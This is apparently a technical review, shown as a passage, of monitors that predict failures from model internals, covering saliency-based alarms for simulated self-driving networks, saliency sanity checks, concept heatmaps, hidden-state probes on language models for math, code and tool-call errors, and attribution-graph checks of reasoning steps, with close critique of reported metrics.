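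Precision could help here if the false alarms came from the damaged models' own laps, but the paper gives two accounts of where they came from. According to its description of the method, the researchers counted false alarms on normal laps, but according to its discussion of the results, they measured precision in abnormal conditions. If the false alarms came from normal laps, we can't tell from them how often ThirdEye goes off while a damaged model is driving safely.

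Comparing ThirdEye's alarm rate just before a damaged model fails with its rate during safe stretches of the same model's drive would show whether it predicts failures or only detects that the model is damaged. Suppose it raises an alarm in 95% of the windows before a failure. A rate of 90% in the safe windows would mean it is detecting a damaged model, while a rate of 10% would mean it is predicting failures. An AUROC computed separately for each damaged model would make the same comparison without depending on the alarm threshold.

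Sharp bends could make saliency maps seem better at predicting failures than they are. The maps may look unusual in every sharp bend, and most failures may happen there too. A careful test would therefore compare passes through the same bend, including some where the car left the road and some where it didn't.

Recognizing a bad model is still useful, since it could show that a software update had broken the steering network. But a driver with such a monitor would learn only that the car is unfit to drive, not when to take over the steering.

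### Ensembles on the same simulator

*Predicting Safety Misbehaviours in Autonomous Driving Systems using Uncertainty Quantification* (Grewal, Tonella and Stocco, 2024) compares ThirdEye and SelfOracle with two direct measures of uncertainty on the same three groups of laps. A deep ensemble consists of several copies of the same network, each trained from a different random starting point. The copies should disagree more on unfamiliar roads, so the variance of their steering angles serves as the warning score. Monte Carlo dropout runs each image through a single network many times, with randomly chosen parts switched off each time, and measures how much the steering angle varies.

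They also corrected a problem with the time windows. The earlier tests had treated 15 frames as one second throughout, but different computers had recorded the three groups of laps at different frame rates. Grewal and colleagues worked out the actual frame rate of each lap. Their results, again with precision before recall, look quite different:

| Monitor | Extreme weather | Moderate weather | Damaged models | Average |
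|---|---|---|---|---|
| ThirdEye, frame change | 19%, 94% | 12%, 75% | 43%, 95% | 24%, 88% |
| SelfOracle | 72%, 95% | 44%, 84% | 65%, 57% | 60%, 79% |
| Ensemble of 10 networks | 42%, 100% | 96%, 92% | 100%, 95% | 79%, 96% |
| Ensemble of 50 networks | 100%, 100% | 91%, 90% | 98%, 93% | 96%, 94% |

SelfOracle now had higher precision and recall than ThirdEye in both kinds of bad weather, but ThirdEye still caught far more of the damaged models' failures. The ensembles did best overall, and Monte Carlo dropout had about the same F3 score as SelfOracle. ThirdEye was the slowest monitor. It took 105 times as long per image as the ensembles because it has to compute a saliency map each time.

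Besides changing the time windows, Grewal and colleagues tried five thresholds and reported each monitor's results at the one that worked best on these same laps. The best threshold was the 95th percentile for ThirdEye, the 99th for SelfOracle and the 99.9th for the ensembles. A stricter threshold means fewer false alarms, which probably explains some of SelfOracle's gain in precision. Because the researchers chose the thresholds using results from these laps, all the monitors would probably do somewhat worse on new drives.

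ThirdEye's recall on damaged models fell from 99% one second before the failure to 91% three seconds before. The recall of the ensemble of 50 fell further, from 100% to 81%. ThirdEye's drop is mild evidence that its alarm isn't always on, since an alarm that was always on would catch every failure at both times.

The ensembles' success on damaged models is surprising because they apparently had no access to those models. Grewal and colleagues built the ensembles from newly trained networks, keeping only those that could drive several laps without leaving the track. These healthy networks then seem to have scored the camera images recorded during the damaged models' drives. Depending on their size, the ensembles caught 92–95% of the failures, about as many as ThirdEye caught by computing gradients inside the damaged models.

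A likely explanation is that a damaged model steers the car into places where a healthy one would rarely be, such as the edge of the lane. Healthy networks have seen few images from there and disagree about how to recover. The warning would then come from the car's position, which a monitor can observe without access to the model. Stocco and colleagues had argued that black-box monitors can't catch failures caused by faults in the model. SelfOracle caught only 57% of them in this test, but that may be because of the score it uses rather than its lack of access to the model's internals.

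The ensembles' near-perfect precision on damaged models warrants the same caution as ThirdEye's, because the paper is again unclear about where the false alarms came from. It doesn't report how often the ensembles raise alarms while a damaged model drives safely, a figure also missing for ThirdEye.

Newer driving monitors can avoid this problem by comparing safe and unsafe moments in the same network's driving. Liang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *SRP*, train a probe on a driving network's internal representations of other road users, the car itself and the road, instead of using saliency maps. On one network, the probe separated the last two seconds before a failure from other moments with an AUROC of 0.833, compared with 0.715 for a score based on how much the car's recent plans and controls had changed. Because all the moments came from one network, the probe can't have achieved this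 score by recognizing a bad network, but it could have done so by recognizing difficult routes.

### Does the map depend on the model?

All this assumes that a saliency map reflects what the network has learned. If it didn't, ThirdEye would be a black-box monitor with a very slow image filter. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, devised two tests of this assumption for image classifiers:

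- They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer, starting from the output. A map that reflects what the network has learned should change drastically.
- They trained a network on images with shuffled labels, so that it could only memorize them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

Some popular methods failed, including Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network. Its maps stayed almost the same even after every layer had become random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple filter that outlines objects and needs no training. A map that highlights the bird in a picture looks sensible to a person, but this method would highlight the bird even for a network that had never been trained on birds.

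Plain gradients passed both tests, and SmoothGrad maps changed substantially when the labels were shuffled. ThirdEye's choice of map therefore looks reasonable, although Adebayo and colleagues didn't test steering networks. Their results for integrated gradients, a related method, suggest some care with absolute values. After they randomized the top layers, the maps had almost no correlation with the originals when they kept the signs. When they ignored the signs, the maps remained similar and still showed the outline of the bird. By default, tf-keras-vis also ignores the signs.

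VisualBackProp, which Mohseni and colleagues used, is more obviously limited because it draws only on PilotNet's image-processing layers. Three further layers turn their output into a steering angle, and scrambling those three would make the car undrivable without changing the map.

The tests themselves have drawn criticism. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the result of randomizing the weights depends on the task. On images with several objects, only one of which determined the label, Guided Backpropagation passed as well. This may be because almost any map will highlight a single object on a plain background, whether or not the network has learned anything. Researchers still use the original test. For instance, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applied it to a new type of image classifier and found little similarity between the maps before and after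 randomization.

Passing is only weak evidence that a map can warn of failures. It shows that the map depends on the network's weights, but that dependence may be unrelated to the network's next mistake. A variation would test ThirdEye more directly. Researchers could use the healthy network to compute maps for the damaged models' recorded drives. If the alarms were just as accurate, then ThirdEye, like the ensembles, would be responding to the car's surroundings and not to the fault in the model.

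### Heatmaps of named concepts

A saliency map can show that a network relied on the lower left corner of an image, but not what it recognized there. Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, replaced the pixels with concepts that have names, such as "wheels", "metallic" and "ears". They tested the idea on an image classifier with ten classes, including trucks, ships and dogs, and not on a driving system. Their monitor works as follows:

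1. It translates the classifier's internal features into those of CLIP, a model that learned from captioned images and can measure how well a picture matches a phrase.
2. It compares 18 concepts two at a time and records which one matches the image better. A truck should be more "metallic" than "ears", for example. The results form a grid of 324 ones and zeros, which is the heatmap.
3. For each class, the researchers have prepared one typical heatmap from correct answers and another from wrong ones. The monitor flags an answer if the new heatmap is more like the typical wrong one.

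The results are hard to make sense of. The monitor caught between 50% and 100% of the errors in individual classes, but the same table gives an overall figure of 16%, which is too low to be an average of those numbers. Neither figure matches the detection accuracy of about 80% that Hu and colleagues give in their summary. The test sample was also tiny. The classifier made only 163 errors on 5,000 test images, and Hu and colleagues used three-quarters of those to prepare the typical heatmaps, which left about 41 errors for the test, or four per class.

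The false alarm rate also varied widely between classes. The monitor wrongly flagged 4% of the correct answers for birds and 92% of those for horses and similar animals. Only about 3% of the classifier's answers are wrong, so even a moderate false alarm rate means that most alarms are false. In the overall row, the monitor caught 16% of errors and flagged 5% of correct answers, which implies that about one alarm in ten is right. Averaging the ten classes instead gives 74% caught and 28% flagged, or one correct alarm in twelve. Hu and colleagues don't compare the monitor with the classifier's maximum probability, which takes almost no computation.

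The method should work better for errors that arise in the classifier's last layer than for those that arise in its internal features. In one example from Hu and colleagues, the features still matched a ship, but the last layer predicted "dog". A heatmap full of ship concepts should look suspicious next to that prediction. In another example, the features of a ship resembled those of a frog. If the classifier then predicts "frog", the heatmap and the prediction agree, and the monitor has little evidence of an error. Hu and colleagues could sort 145 of the 163 errors in this way and found that 61 of those 145 (42%) arose in the features.

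The heatmaps may be more useful for repairing a classifier than for monitoring it. Among trucks whose features had gone wrong, the largest departures from the normal heatmap mostly involved "wheels" and "text". A developer could collect more training images of trucks with visible wheels or lettering, and a few false alarms would not interfere with that.

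## Probes on a language model's hidden states

While a language model processes text, it computes a hidden state for every token at every layer. Qwen3-4B, a small model with public weights, has 36 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 2,560 numbers. A probe takes one or more of these lists and estimates whether the model's answer is wrong. Tan and colleagues found that probes detected some of the errors that a model repeats in every sample. Checking whether the samples agree can't catch these errors. How well a probe works depends a lot on whether it reads the hidden states before the model has written anything, partway through the answer, or once the answer is complete.

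### Building a probe

Most researchers build a probe in roughly the same way:

1. They give the model questions with known answers and record its hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
2. They label each answer 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right.
3. They set some questions aside for testing. If the model answered a question several times, all its answers must stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise the probe could score well just by recognizing the question.
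4. They fit a logistic regression to the remaining examples.
5. They choose the layer and token that work best, without using the test questions, and then run the finished probe on the test questions once.

Logistic regression multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds the results together with a constant b, and turns the total into a probability of failure:

$$p = \sigma(w\cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

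Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, and the probe had learned weights of 1.5 and −0.5 and a constant of −1. The state (2, 1) would give a total of 1.5 and a failure probability of 82%. The state (0, 2) would give a total of −2 and a failure probability of 12%.

Fitting the probe means finding the weights that make this loss as small as possible, where y is the label of each training example:

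$$L=-\sum_i\left[y_i\ln p_i+(1-y_i)\ln(1-p_i)\right]+\lambda\lVert w\rVert^2$$

The sum is large when the probe gives a low probability to what happened. The last term penalizes large weights, and λ sets how strongly. The penalty matters because a hidden state usually has more numbers than the researchers have examples. In *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, Di Cicco (2026) trained probes for Qwen3-4B on about 355 programming tasks at a time. With 2,560 weights and 355 examples, a regression without a penalty could probably fit any labels perfectly, even random ones.

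A probe can also look better than it is if researchers try every layer on the test questions and report the best result, since some of that result is luck. Di Cicco avoided this by choosing the layer within the training tasks, each time fitting on four-fifths of them and scoring the remaining fifth, and then running only the chosen probe on the test tasks. Over 50 random splits of 444 tasks, the chosen probes averaged an AUROC of 0.881. The choice of layer made little difference, since all eight upper layers that Di Cicco recorded scored between 0.873 and 0.878 in training.

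The length of the task description alone predicts failure with an AUROC of 0.657. To check whether the probe relied only on length, Di Cicco estimated how each of the 2,560 numbers changes with length and subtracted that part. The probe's AUROC fell only to 0.842. The probe may still rely on other features of the task, such as its topic. Di Cicco also cut off each answer at 1,024 tokens, so the probe may partly be predicting which programs will exceed that limit.

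### Before the answer

Di Cicco's probe reads the hidden state at the last token of the prompt. That state depends only on the prompt, so two attempts at the same question get the same score, even if one succeeds and the other fails. A probe at this position can estimate how likely the model is to fail on a question, but it can't predict which attempt will fail.

Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, tested this kind of probe on models with 1.5 to 20 billion parameters, including several versions of Qwen2.5, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B. The tasks were programming problems and math problems from school level to the AIME competition. The probes read the hidden state at one of the fixed tokens that follow every question and mark the start of the model's turn. For most of the math tests, a model answered each question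 five times, and the researchers counted the model as successful if its most common answer was right.

The probes were compared with two baselines that use only the text of the question: its word count and a classifier based on which words appear in it. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the probe had an AUROC of 0.80 on math, compared with 0.72 for the word classifier and 0.66 for the word count. In some cases, a baseline did better. When the small general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B gave a single answer to each math question, the word count scored 0.73 and the probe 0.68. On programming tasks for the DeepSeek model, the word classifier scored 0.83 and the probe 0.81.

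GPT-OSS-20B has three settings for how long it reasons before answering. As it reasoned longer, its accuracy on MATH, a standard set of competition problems, rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. But these numbers don't describe the same questions. The AUROC is an average over three datasets, and on MATH itself it hardly changed:

| AUROC for GPT-OSS-20B | Test questions | Low reasoning | Medium | High |
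|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe, MATH | 5,000 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| Probe, GSM8K (school math) | 1,319 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.68 |
| Probe, AIME 2025 | 30 | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.38 |
| Probe, average of these three | | 0.78 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Word classifier, same average | | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.58 |
| Word count, same average | | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.46 |
| Probe, AMC (school competitions) | 2,975 | 0.79 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

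Most of the fall in the average comes from AIME. At the high setting, the model got 28 of the 30 AIME questions right, so the score of 0.38 depends on just two wrong answers. Without AIME, the average would fall only from 0.81 to 0.77. AMC gives better evidence that the signal weakens. Its AUROC fell by 0.10 over almost 3,000 questions, while accuracy rose from 60% to 84%.

A small neural network averaged 0.76 at the high setting, so Lugoloobi and colleagues suggest that the information may still be present in a form that a linear probe can't detect. That average also depends on the two AIME errors. The small network did worse than the linear probe on MATH and GSM8K, and no better on AMC.

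A simpler explanation is that long reasoning gives the model more chances to go wrong or to recover, and the prompt doesn't determine which will happen. The AMC questions have difficulty ratings based on how well students did on them, and the probes predicted those ratings at every setting, with a rank correlation of 0.83 or 0.84. When the probes predicted the model's own success rate, the correlation fell from 0.58 at the low setting to 0.40 at the high one. How hard people find a question had less to do with whether the model would fail at the high setting.

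Even an imperfect prediction can save money. Lugoloobi and colleagues used the probes to send each question to one of five options: the DeepSeek model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, or GPT-OSS-20B at any of its three settings. Their router picks the option i with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i - \lambda \hat c_i$$

where p̂ is the predicted chance of success, ĉ is the cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and λ sets how much cost matters. On MATH, the router matched the 92% accuracy of GPT-OSS-20B's high setting at about 70% lower cost. On AIME 2025 it matched the high setting's 93.3% and saved 37%.

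The 70% saving looks less impressive next to the medium setting, which cost about 71% less than the high setting and answered 91.4% of the MATH questions correctly without a probe. The router cost slightly more than the medium setting and answered 92.1% correctly. Its advantage was clearer on AIME, where the medium setting scored 83.3%, although the difference was only three questions. On GSM8K, the router had no advantage over always using Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

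### Partway through an answer

A probe that reads the hidden state later can use what the model has done so far. Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, read the hidden state at the equals sign in sums such as 327+471=, just before the model wrote the first digit of the answer. They used Gemma 2 2B, which is small enough to get many three-digit sums wrong. They trained one probe to read the digit the model was about to write and another to read the correct digit. In the deepest layers, both probes were right about 90% of the time or more. A monitor flagged an error when the two disagreed. Most versions of this monitor were over 90% accurate on a set in which half of the model's answers were wrong.

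In the model's deeper layers, the hidden states for the digits 0 to 9 lie roughly on a circle. One probe reads the digit by projecting the hidden state onto a plane, measuring its angle θ, and computing 10θ/2π. For example, an angle of 252 degrees gives 7.

A powerful enough probe might do the addition itself instead of reading an answer the model has already computed. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026), a study of how models reason about code, describes this as a general problem with probes. Sun and colleagues checked for it at an early layer, where their probes could read nearly every digit of the two numbers to be added. Probes at that layer still couldn't predict the correct sum, which became readable only much deeper in the network. So the probes were probably not adding the numbers themselves, although they may have worked out the answer from the model's partial result.

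The same monitor, trained only on plain sums, was about 85% accurate on word-problem steps that involved only addition. Sun and colleagues then asked the model to redo each step the monitor flagged, of which 178 were wrong and 22 were right. With the best wording of the request, the model fixed only 21 of the wrong steps (11.8%) and left all the right ones unchanged.

The answer to a question may be only a few words of a long response. If a model is asked for the host city of the 1904 Games and writes "The 1904 Games took place in Chicago, a city on Lake Michigan", only "Chicago" answers the question. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Know More Than They Show* that a linear probe detects errors better if it reads the hidden states at the tokens that contain the exact answer. Their probe detected errors better than existing methods did.

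Orgad and colleagues also found that hidden states sometimes contain the correct answer while the model gives the same wrong answer every time. This may explain how Tan and colleagues' probes caught some of these errors. But a probe trained on one skill did not reliably work on others, which is evidence against a single signal for truth in the network.

### Tool calls and finished programs

Agents act through tool calls, short pieces of code that trigger an action in other software, such as booking a flight. A badly formatted date in a call will usually cause an error message, but a wrong date in the right format may go unnoticed. In *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) trained probes on the hidden state at the last token of each call. The software hasn't run the call at that point, so an alarm could still stop it.

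The study tested 18 models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on 750 requests each, and excluded the least accurate models from the probe analysis. For most of the remaining models, the probes had an AUROC above 0.80 at most layers, with the best results in the middle and later ones. The baseline was perplexity, which is higher when a model gives its own tokens low probabilities. Perplexity had an average AUROC of 0.62 for models with about 8 billion parameters and 0.80 for those with 70 billion.

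Developers can't anticipate every mistake, so Yeats and colleagues also trained probes on some kinds of error and tested them on others. For example, a probe might be trained on wrong values and missing arguments, then tested on invented tools and wrong data types. Many of the probes still had an AUROC above 0.75, which suggests they had learned something more general than the signs of one kind of mistake.

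Programs are harder to judge because a single character can break them. *On LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness* (Ribeiro, Spiess and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's hidden states for correct and incorrect programs that attempt the same task. Using the main difference between the two groups to rank new programs, without running them, worked better than using the model's token probabilities or its stated confidence. The best accuracy at picking the correct program from four ranged from 41% to 63%, depending on the model and test set, compared with 25% for guessing.

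A correct and an incorrect program can differ in much more than the bug. For example, they may use different variable names, or one may use a loop where the other uses a single expression. Ribeiro, Abdulsattar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Robustness of LLMs' Internal Representation of Code Correctness*, expected that removing these differences would give a cleaner signal. They took correct programs and made an incorrect version of each with one small change, such as replacing a plus with a minus. Probes based on these pairs separated the two versions accurately on one set of tasks, but did not get better at ranking programs that a model had written. The researchers also tested 576 combinations of prompt wording, tokens read and ways of computing the signal, and none was best for both of the study's two sets of tasks.

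Results on code also differ on how much of an answer a probe should use. In Klassert (2026), *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation*, probes on a single token reached an AUROC of up to 0.90 on programming problems. Networks that processed the hidden states of the whole program did not perform consistently better.

Klassert also tried to locate the bug in programs known to be wrong. The three lines ranked most suspicious included a faulty one up to 81% of the time, though this is less impressive the more lines are faulty. Klassert counted a line as faulty if an automatic repair changed it, which applied to 42% of the lines in one model's wrong programs and 17% in another's. If the faulty lines were spread evenly, three lines picked at random would include one about 80% of the time for the first model and 43% for the second.

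### Reading the whole answer

Gnosis, introduced in *Can LLMs Predict Their Own Failures?* (Ghasemabadi and Niu, 2025), uses much more of the network than an ordinary probe. It consists of two small networks with 5 million parameters in total. One reads the last layer's hidden states for the whole prompt and answer. The other reads the attention maps, which record how much each token draws on each earlier token (some driving papers use the same term for saliency maps). Gnosis shrinks both inputs to a fixed size, so a long answer takes almost no longer to check than a short one. In one test, it took about 25 milliseconds per answer.

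Ghasemabadi and Niu trained a separate Gnosis for each model, using about 14,000 math problems and 40,000 trivia questions. They labeled the answers automatically by comparing them with the known solutions. For GPT-OSS-20B, producing the answers and training Gnosis cost about $25. The table shows the AUROC on new questions, including academic ones of a kind that Gnosis had not trained on:

| Model | Math competitions | Trivia | Academic questions |
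|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| Qwen3 4B Thinking | 0.96 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Qwen3 4B Instruct | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.97 | 0.86 | 0.83 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3 1.7B, probe on the final answer token only | 0.86 | 0.71 | 0.69 |

On Qwen3 1.7B, Gnosis beat the single-token probe by 0.09 to 0.16. Ghasemabadi and Niu conclude that signs of an error are spread over the whole answer. Klassert's results don't support this for code, but the two studies used different networks and tasks. Adding attention maps to the hidden states helped mainly with longer reasoning. On trivia, the hidden states alone did about as well.

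The test left out answers that had not reached a valid result within 12,000 tokens. These are also failures, though checking the length would catch many of them. On GPT-OSS-20B's math answers, Gnosis did worse than Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 0.92 when judging the same answers.

Gnosis was trained only on complete answers, but given just the first 40% of an answer, it was nearly as accurate as at the end. An operator could stop a failing answer at that point and save the rest of the computation, but it would be hard to tell when that point had been reached, because an answer's length isn't known in advance.

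### A model's judgment of its own answer

The probes described so far predict errors from a model's hidden states, but they don't show whether the model itself uses that information. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026) investigated this in *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, using Gemma 3 27B, which answered 75.5% of 7,227 trivia questions correctly. They showed the model each of its answers again and asked whether it was correct. The model answered yes for 98% of its right answers, but also for 68% of its wrong ones. When they asked it for a new answer, its accuracy rose to 79.2%.

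A probe trained on the hidden state at the line break right after the answer predicted the model's verdict on that answer with an AUROC of 0.986. A language model processes text from left to right, so this state can't depend on the request to check the answer, which comes later. The verdict was therefore largely settled before the request. Among wrong answers alone, the probe predicted which ones the model would reject with an AUROC of 0.958, compared with 0.715 for the model's stated confidence and token probabilities combined.

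But a probe can predict the model's verdict without detecting its errors. The probe's score correlated at 0.91 with how strongly the model leaned toward yes or no, but at only 0.46 with whether the answer was right. A monitor that matched the model's verdicts would miss the same 68% of errors. A probe trained on a different label did better, predicting whether the model's second answer would be right with an AUROC of 0.891. Most second answers were the same as the first, so this is close to a test of detecting errors.

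Kumaran and colleagues also asked whether the signal only reflects a general sense of knowing the topic. For each question, they sampled 20 answers, measured the share that were right, and trained a second probe to predict that share from the same hidden state. They then compared the weights of the two probes using cosine similarity:

$$\cos(w_1,w_2)=\frac{w_1\cdot w_2}{\lVert w_1\rVert\,\lVert w_2\rVert}$$

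The result is 1 if the two lists of weights point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. It was 0.007, so the probes were almost at right angles. Kumaran and colleagues take this to confirm that the error signal is not a stand-in for the difficulty of the question.

The cosine alone can't establish that. Suppose one probe uses only the first number in a hidden state and another uses only the second. Their weights are orthogonal, but if the two numbers always rise and fall together, so will the probes' scores. In the study, a probe trained to predict the model's verdicts on a language-comprehension task had a cosine similarity of only 0.13 with the trivia probe, yet it predicted the trivia verdicts with an AUROC of 0.934.

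A separate analysis by Kumaran and colleagues gives better evidence. They predicted whether the model would change its answer, using its stated confidence, token probabilities, verdict and the share of sampled answers that were right. Adding the probe's score raised the AUROC from 0.919 to 0.958, so the hidden state contained information that the share of right answers, their measure of whether the model knew the topic, didn't capture.

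To find out whether the signal affects the verdict, they changed the hidden states directly. They first hid the answer from the model by replacing its tokens with averages taken from other questions, and the model could no longer tell right answers from wrong ones. They then restored the original hidden state at a single position:

- Restoring it at the line break, at layer 30, brought back about 74% of the model's ability to detect errors.
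- Restoring it at the last token of the answer, at layer 15, brought back nearly all of it.
- Restoring it one token after the line break, or nine tokens after, had no effect, even though probes could read the signal there too.

The last result shows that a probe can find information that doesn't affect what the model does next. In a second experiment, the researchers left the answer visible and removed only the state at the line break. This changed nothing, apparently because the last token of the answer carried the same information. When they disrupted both positions, the model's error detection declined more than when they disrupted the answer token alone.

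These interventions show that the signal helps cause the model's verdict, but not that it helped cause the original mistake, which the model had already made.

The signal was also a weak predictor of which mistakes the model could fix. Among 856 wrong answers that the model changed, a probe predicted which new answers would be right with an AUROC of 0.614. The model's stated confidence and token probabilities predicted this no better than chance. The main results also held for Qwen 2.5 7B.

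### Larger models

Most of these probes read models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters, and the largest models in the tool-calling study had 70 billion. All of these models have public weights. Outside researchers can't record the hidden states of models such as Claude or Gemini, so these studies don't show how well probes would work on the most capable systems.

The tool-calling study gives the best evidence on whether probes work better on larger models. Probes on the 70-billion-parameter models had an average AUROC about 0.06 higher than probes on models of about 8 billion parameters. Accuracy doesn't seem to explain the difference, since it had almost no relation to how well the probes worked among nine models of about 8 billion parameters. But the larger and smaller models also differed in their training, so size may not be the cause.

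Perplexity improved more with size, by 0.18. The probes were still ahead at 70 billion parameters, but by a smaller margin. If the gap keeps shrinking, probes on the largest models could be very accurate but add little to what the token probabilities already show.

Probes are also harder to build and test on better models, because these models make fewer errors. Yeats and colleagues tested each probe on 225 tool calls from a model that was at least 80% accurate, so each test included at most 45 errors and often far fewer. In an extreme case, GPT-OSS-20B made only two mistakes on AIME. Harder questions would produce more errors, but a probe trained on those errors might not recognize the rare mistakes a model makes in everyday use.

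## Attribution graphs and errors in reasoning steps

A probe estimates the probability of failure from a hidden state, but it doesn't show how the model arrived at that state. Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) tried to trace that computation in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. Their method, Circuit-based Reasoning Verification (CRV), builds an attribution graph for each step of a model's written reasoning. The graph maps how parts of the network influenced each other and the output, and a classifier uses it to predict whether the step is wrong. They tested CRV on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, and intended it as a research tool, not as a monitor for everyday use.

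### From a reasoning step to a graph

In each layer of a language model, attention moves information between tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) then processes each token's hidden state separately. MLPs are hard to interpret because a single number inside one may respond to many unrelated things. CRV's first stage therefore replaces every MLP with a transcoder, a network trained to imitate the MLP's output using units called features, which are easier to interpret. Ideally, each feature responds to one recognizable thing, such as multiplication.

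Llama's transcoders take in a list x of 4,096 numbers and compute 131,072 features from it. They keep the 128 largest, set the rest to zero, and estimate the MLP's output m from those that remain:

$$f = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat m = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The W and b terms are numbers that the transcoder learns in training. Few features are active at once, so a researcher can examine them individually.

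The second stage builds the graph. Its nodes are the tokens of the text so far, the active features, and the most likely next tokens. The link from node i to node j has the weight

$$w_{ij} = a_i\, g_{ij}$$

where a is the activity of the first node and g is how much each unit of that activity adds to the input of the second. A feature with an activity of 3 that adds 0.4 per unit gets a link of weight 1.2. The software works backward from the likely next tokens, and the researchers then keep only the nodes and links that account for most of the influence on the output, for example 80%.

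Graphs vary in size, so the third stage reduces each one to the same set of statistics:

- Overall figures include the number of active features, along with the probability of the top next token and the entropy over all of them.
- Feature statistics describe how active and influential the features are and which layers they are in.
- Shape statistics include the shortest path from the text to the output and the density, which is the share of possible links that exist. A graph with 200 nodes has 39,800 possible links, so 3,980 links would give a density of 0.1.

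In the fourth stage, a classifier learns from labeled steps which statistics are associated with errors. It consists of many small decision trees, each of which corrects mistakes of the earlier ones.

### Results on three tasks

Llama evaluated arithmetic expressions and logical expressions built from "True" and "False", and solved school math problems from GSM8K. A larger Llama model labeled each step as right or wrong. For the first two tasks, the researchers also checked the steps with a program and kept only the steps on which both methods agreed. They discarded everything after the first wrong step, since a later step can calculate correctly from a wrong number.

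| | Boolean logic | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | 126,624 | 155,434 | 8,737 |
| Share of steps that are wrong | 0.2% | 1.2% | 6.6% |
| AUROC, CRV | 0.759 | 0.925 | 0.702 |
| AUROC, best baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |
| AUROC, best trained probe | 0.536 | 0.544 | 0.560 |
| CRV's false alarm rate at 95% recall | 79.2% | 37.1% | 79.6% |

The best baseline was maximum probability on Boolean logic and the energy score on the other two tasks. CRV clearly beat both, but it would still make a poor alarm. Among 1,000 GSM8K steps, about 66 are wrong and 934 are right. To catch 63 of the wrong steps, CRV would also flag 744 of the right ones. A reviewer would have to read about 806 steps to find those 63 errors, while 806 steps chosen at random would contain 53.

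Errors are much rarer still on Boolean logic, at 20 steps in 10,000. If a monitor caught ten of these errors, it could raise no more than ten false alarms among the 9,980 correct steps, a rate of 0.1%, for at least half its alarms to be correct. CRV's precision, averaged over all levels of recall, was about 1%, several times better than guessing.

The Boolean result is also uncertain. The test set, a fifth of the data, contained only about 50 wrong steps. When the researchers gave the same statistics to a random forest, another classifier made of decision trees, the AUROC fell from 0.759 to 0.617. On arithmetic, where the test set had several hundred wrong steps, the random forest did slightly better than the original classifier.

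### Simpler signals on the same reasoning

Wrong steps may look different on the page, in which case nobody needs a graph to find them. Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, tried several cheaper signals on solutions that Zhao and colleagues had released:

| AUROC | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Text only: length, position, counts of digits and symbols | 0.817 | 0.708 |
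| The same, plus confidence and hidden-state summaries | 0.856 | 0.750 |
| A separate model trained to grade math steps | 0.942 | 0.866 |
| CRV, in its original test | 0.925 | 0.702 |

On GSM8K, counting characters and noting a step's position worked about as well as CRV. The two tests differ in that Cheung and colleagues kept the steps after the first error, so wrong steps cluster toward the end of a solution and position becomes more useful. But this added only about 260 steps to nearly 9,000, so it probably doesn't explain the whole result. The arithmetic samples differ more between the two tests. On arithmetic, CRV seems to add some information beyond the surface of the text, although the grading model did at least as well without access to Llama's internals.

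CRV's lead over ordinary probes also looks doubtful. The probes scored barely above chance, far below what other studies have found. For Boolean logic and GSM8K, they worked best on the embedding layer, which represents each token before the network's later layers process it. A probe there can learn which words appear in a step, but little about how the model reasoned. Better probes might have closed much of the gap.

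CRV's statistics include ordinary output confidence, so the method doesn't rely only on internal signals. Confidence doesn't seem to account for most of its performance, though. When Zhao and colleagues removed the overall statistics, which include confidence, the arithmetic AUROC fell from 0.925 to 0.896. Removing the feature statistics lowered it to 0.883, and removing the shape statistics lowered it only to 0.909. The groups overlap, so these differences may understate what each contributes. Even so, how active the features are seems to matter more than how they connect.

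If so, a monitor could skip the graph and use the features alone, which would take much less computation. *Step-Level Sparse Autoencoder for Reasoning Process Interpretation* (2026) takes roughly this approach, with features that describe a whole reasoning step. Its classifier predicted whether steps were correct with an accuracy at least 10% higher than always giving the more common answer. That baseline is easy to beat, but the features also worked better than the ordinary hidden states they came from.

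### From one task to another

If reasoning errors had a common signature, a classifier trained on one task should recognize errors on another. Mostly it didn't:

| AUROC by training data | Tested on Boolean logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boolean logic | 0.759 | 0.696 | 0.444 |
| Arithmetic | 0.616 | 0.925 | 0.570 |
| GSM8K | 0.458 | 0.551 | 0.702 |
| All three | 0.652 | 0.905 | 0.706 |
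| Best baseline | 0.588 | 0.765 | 0.626 |

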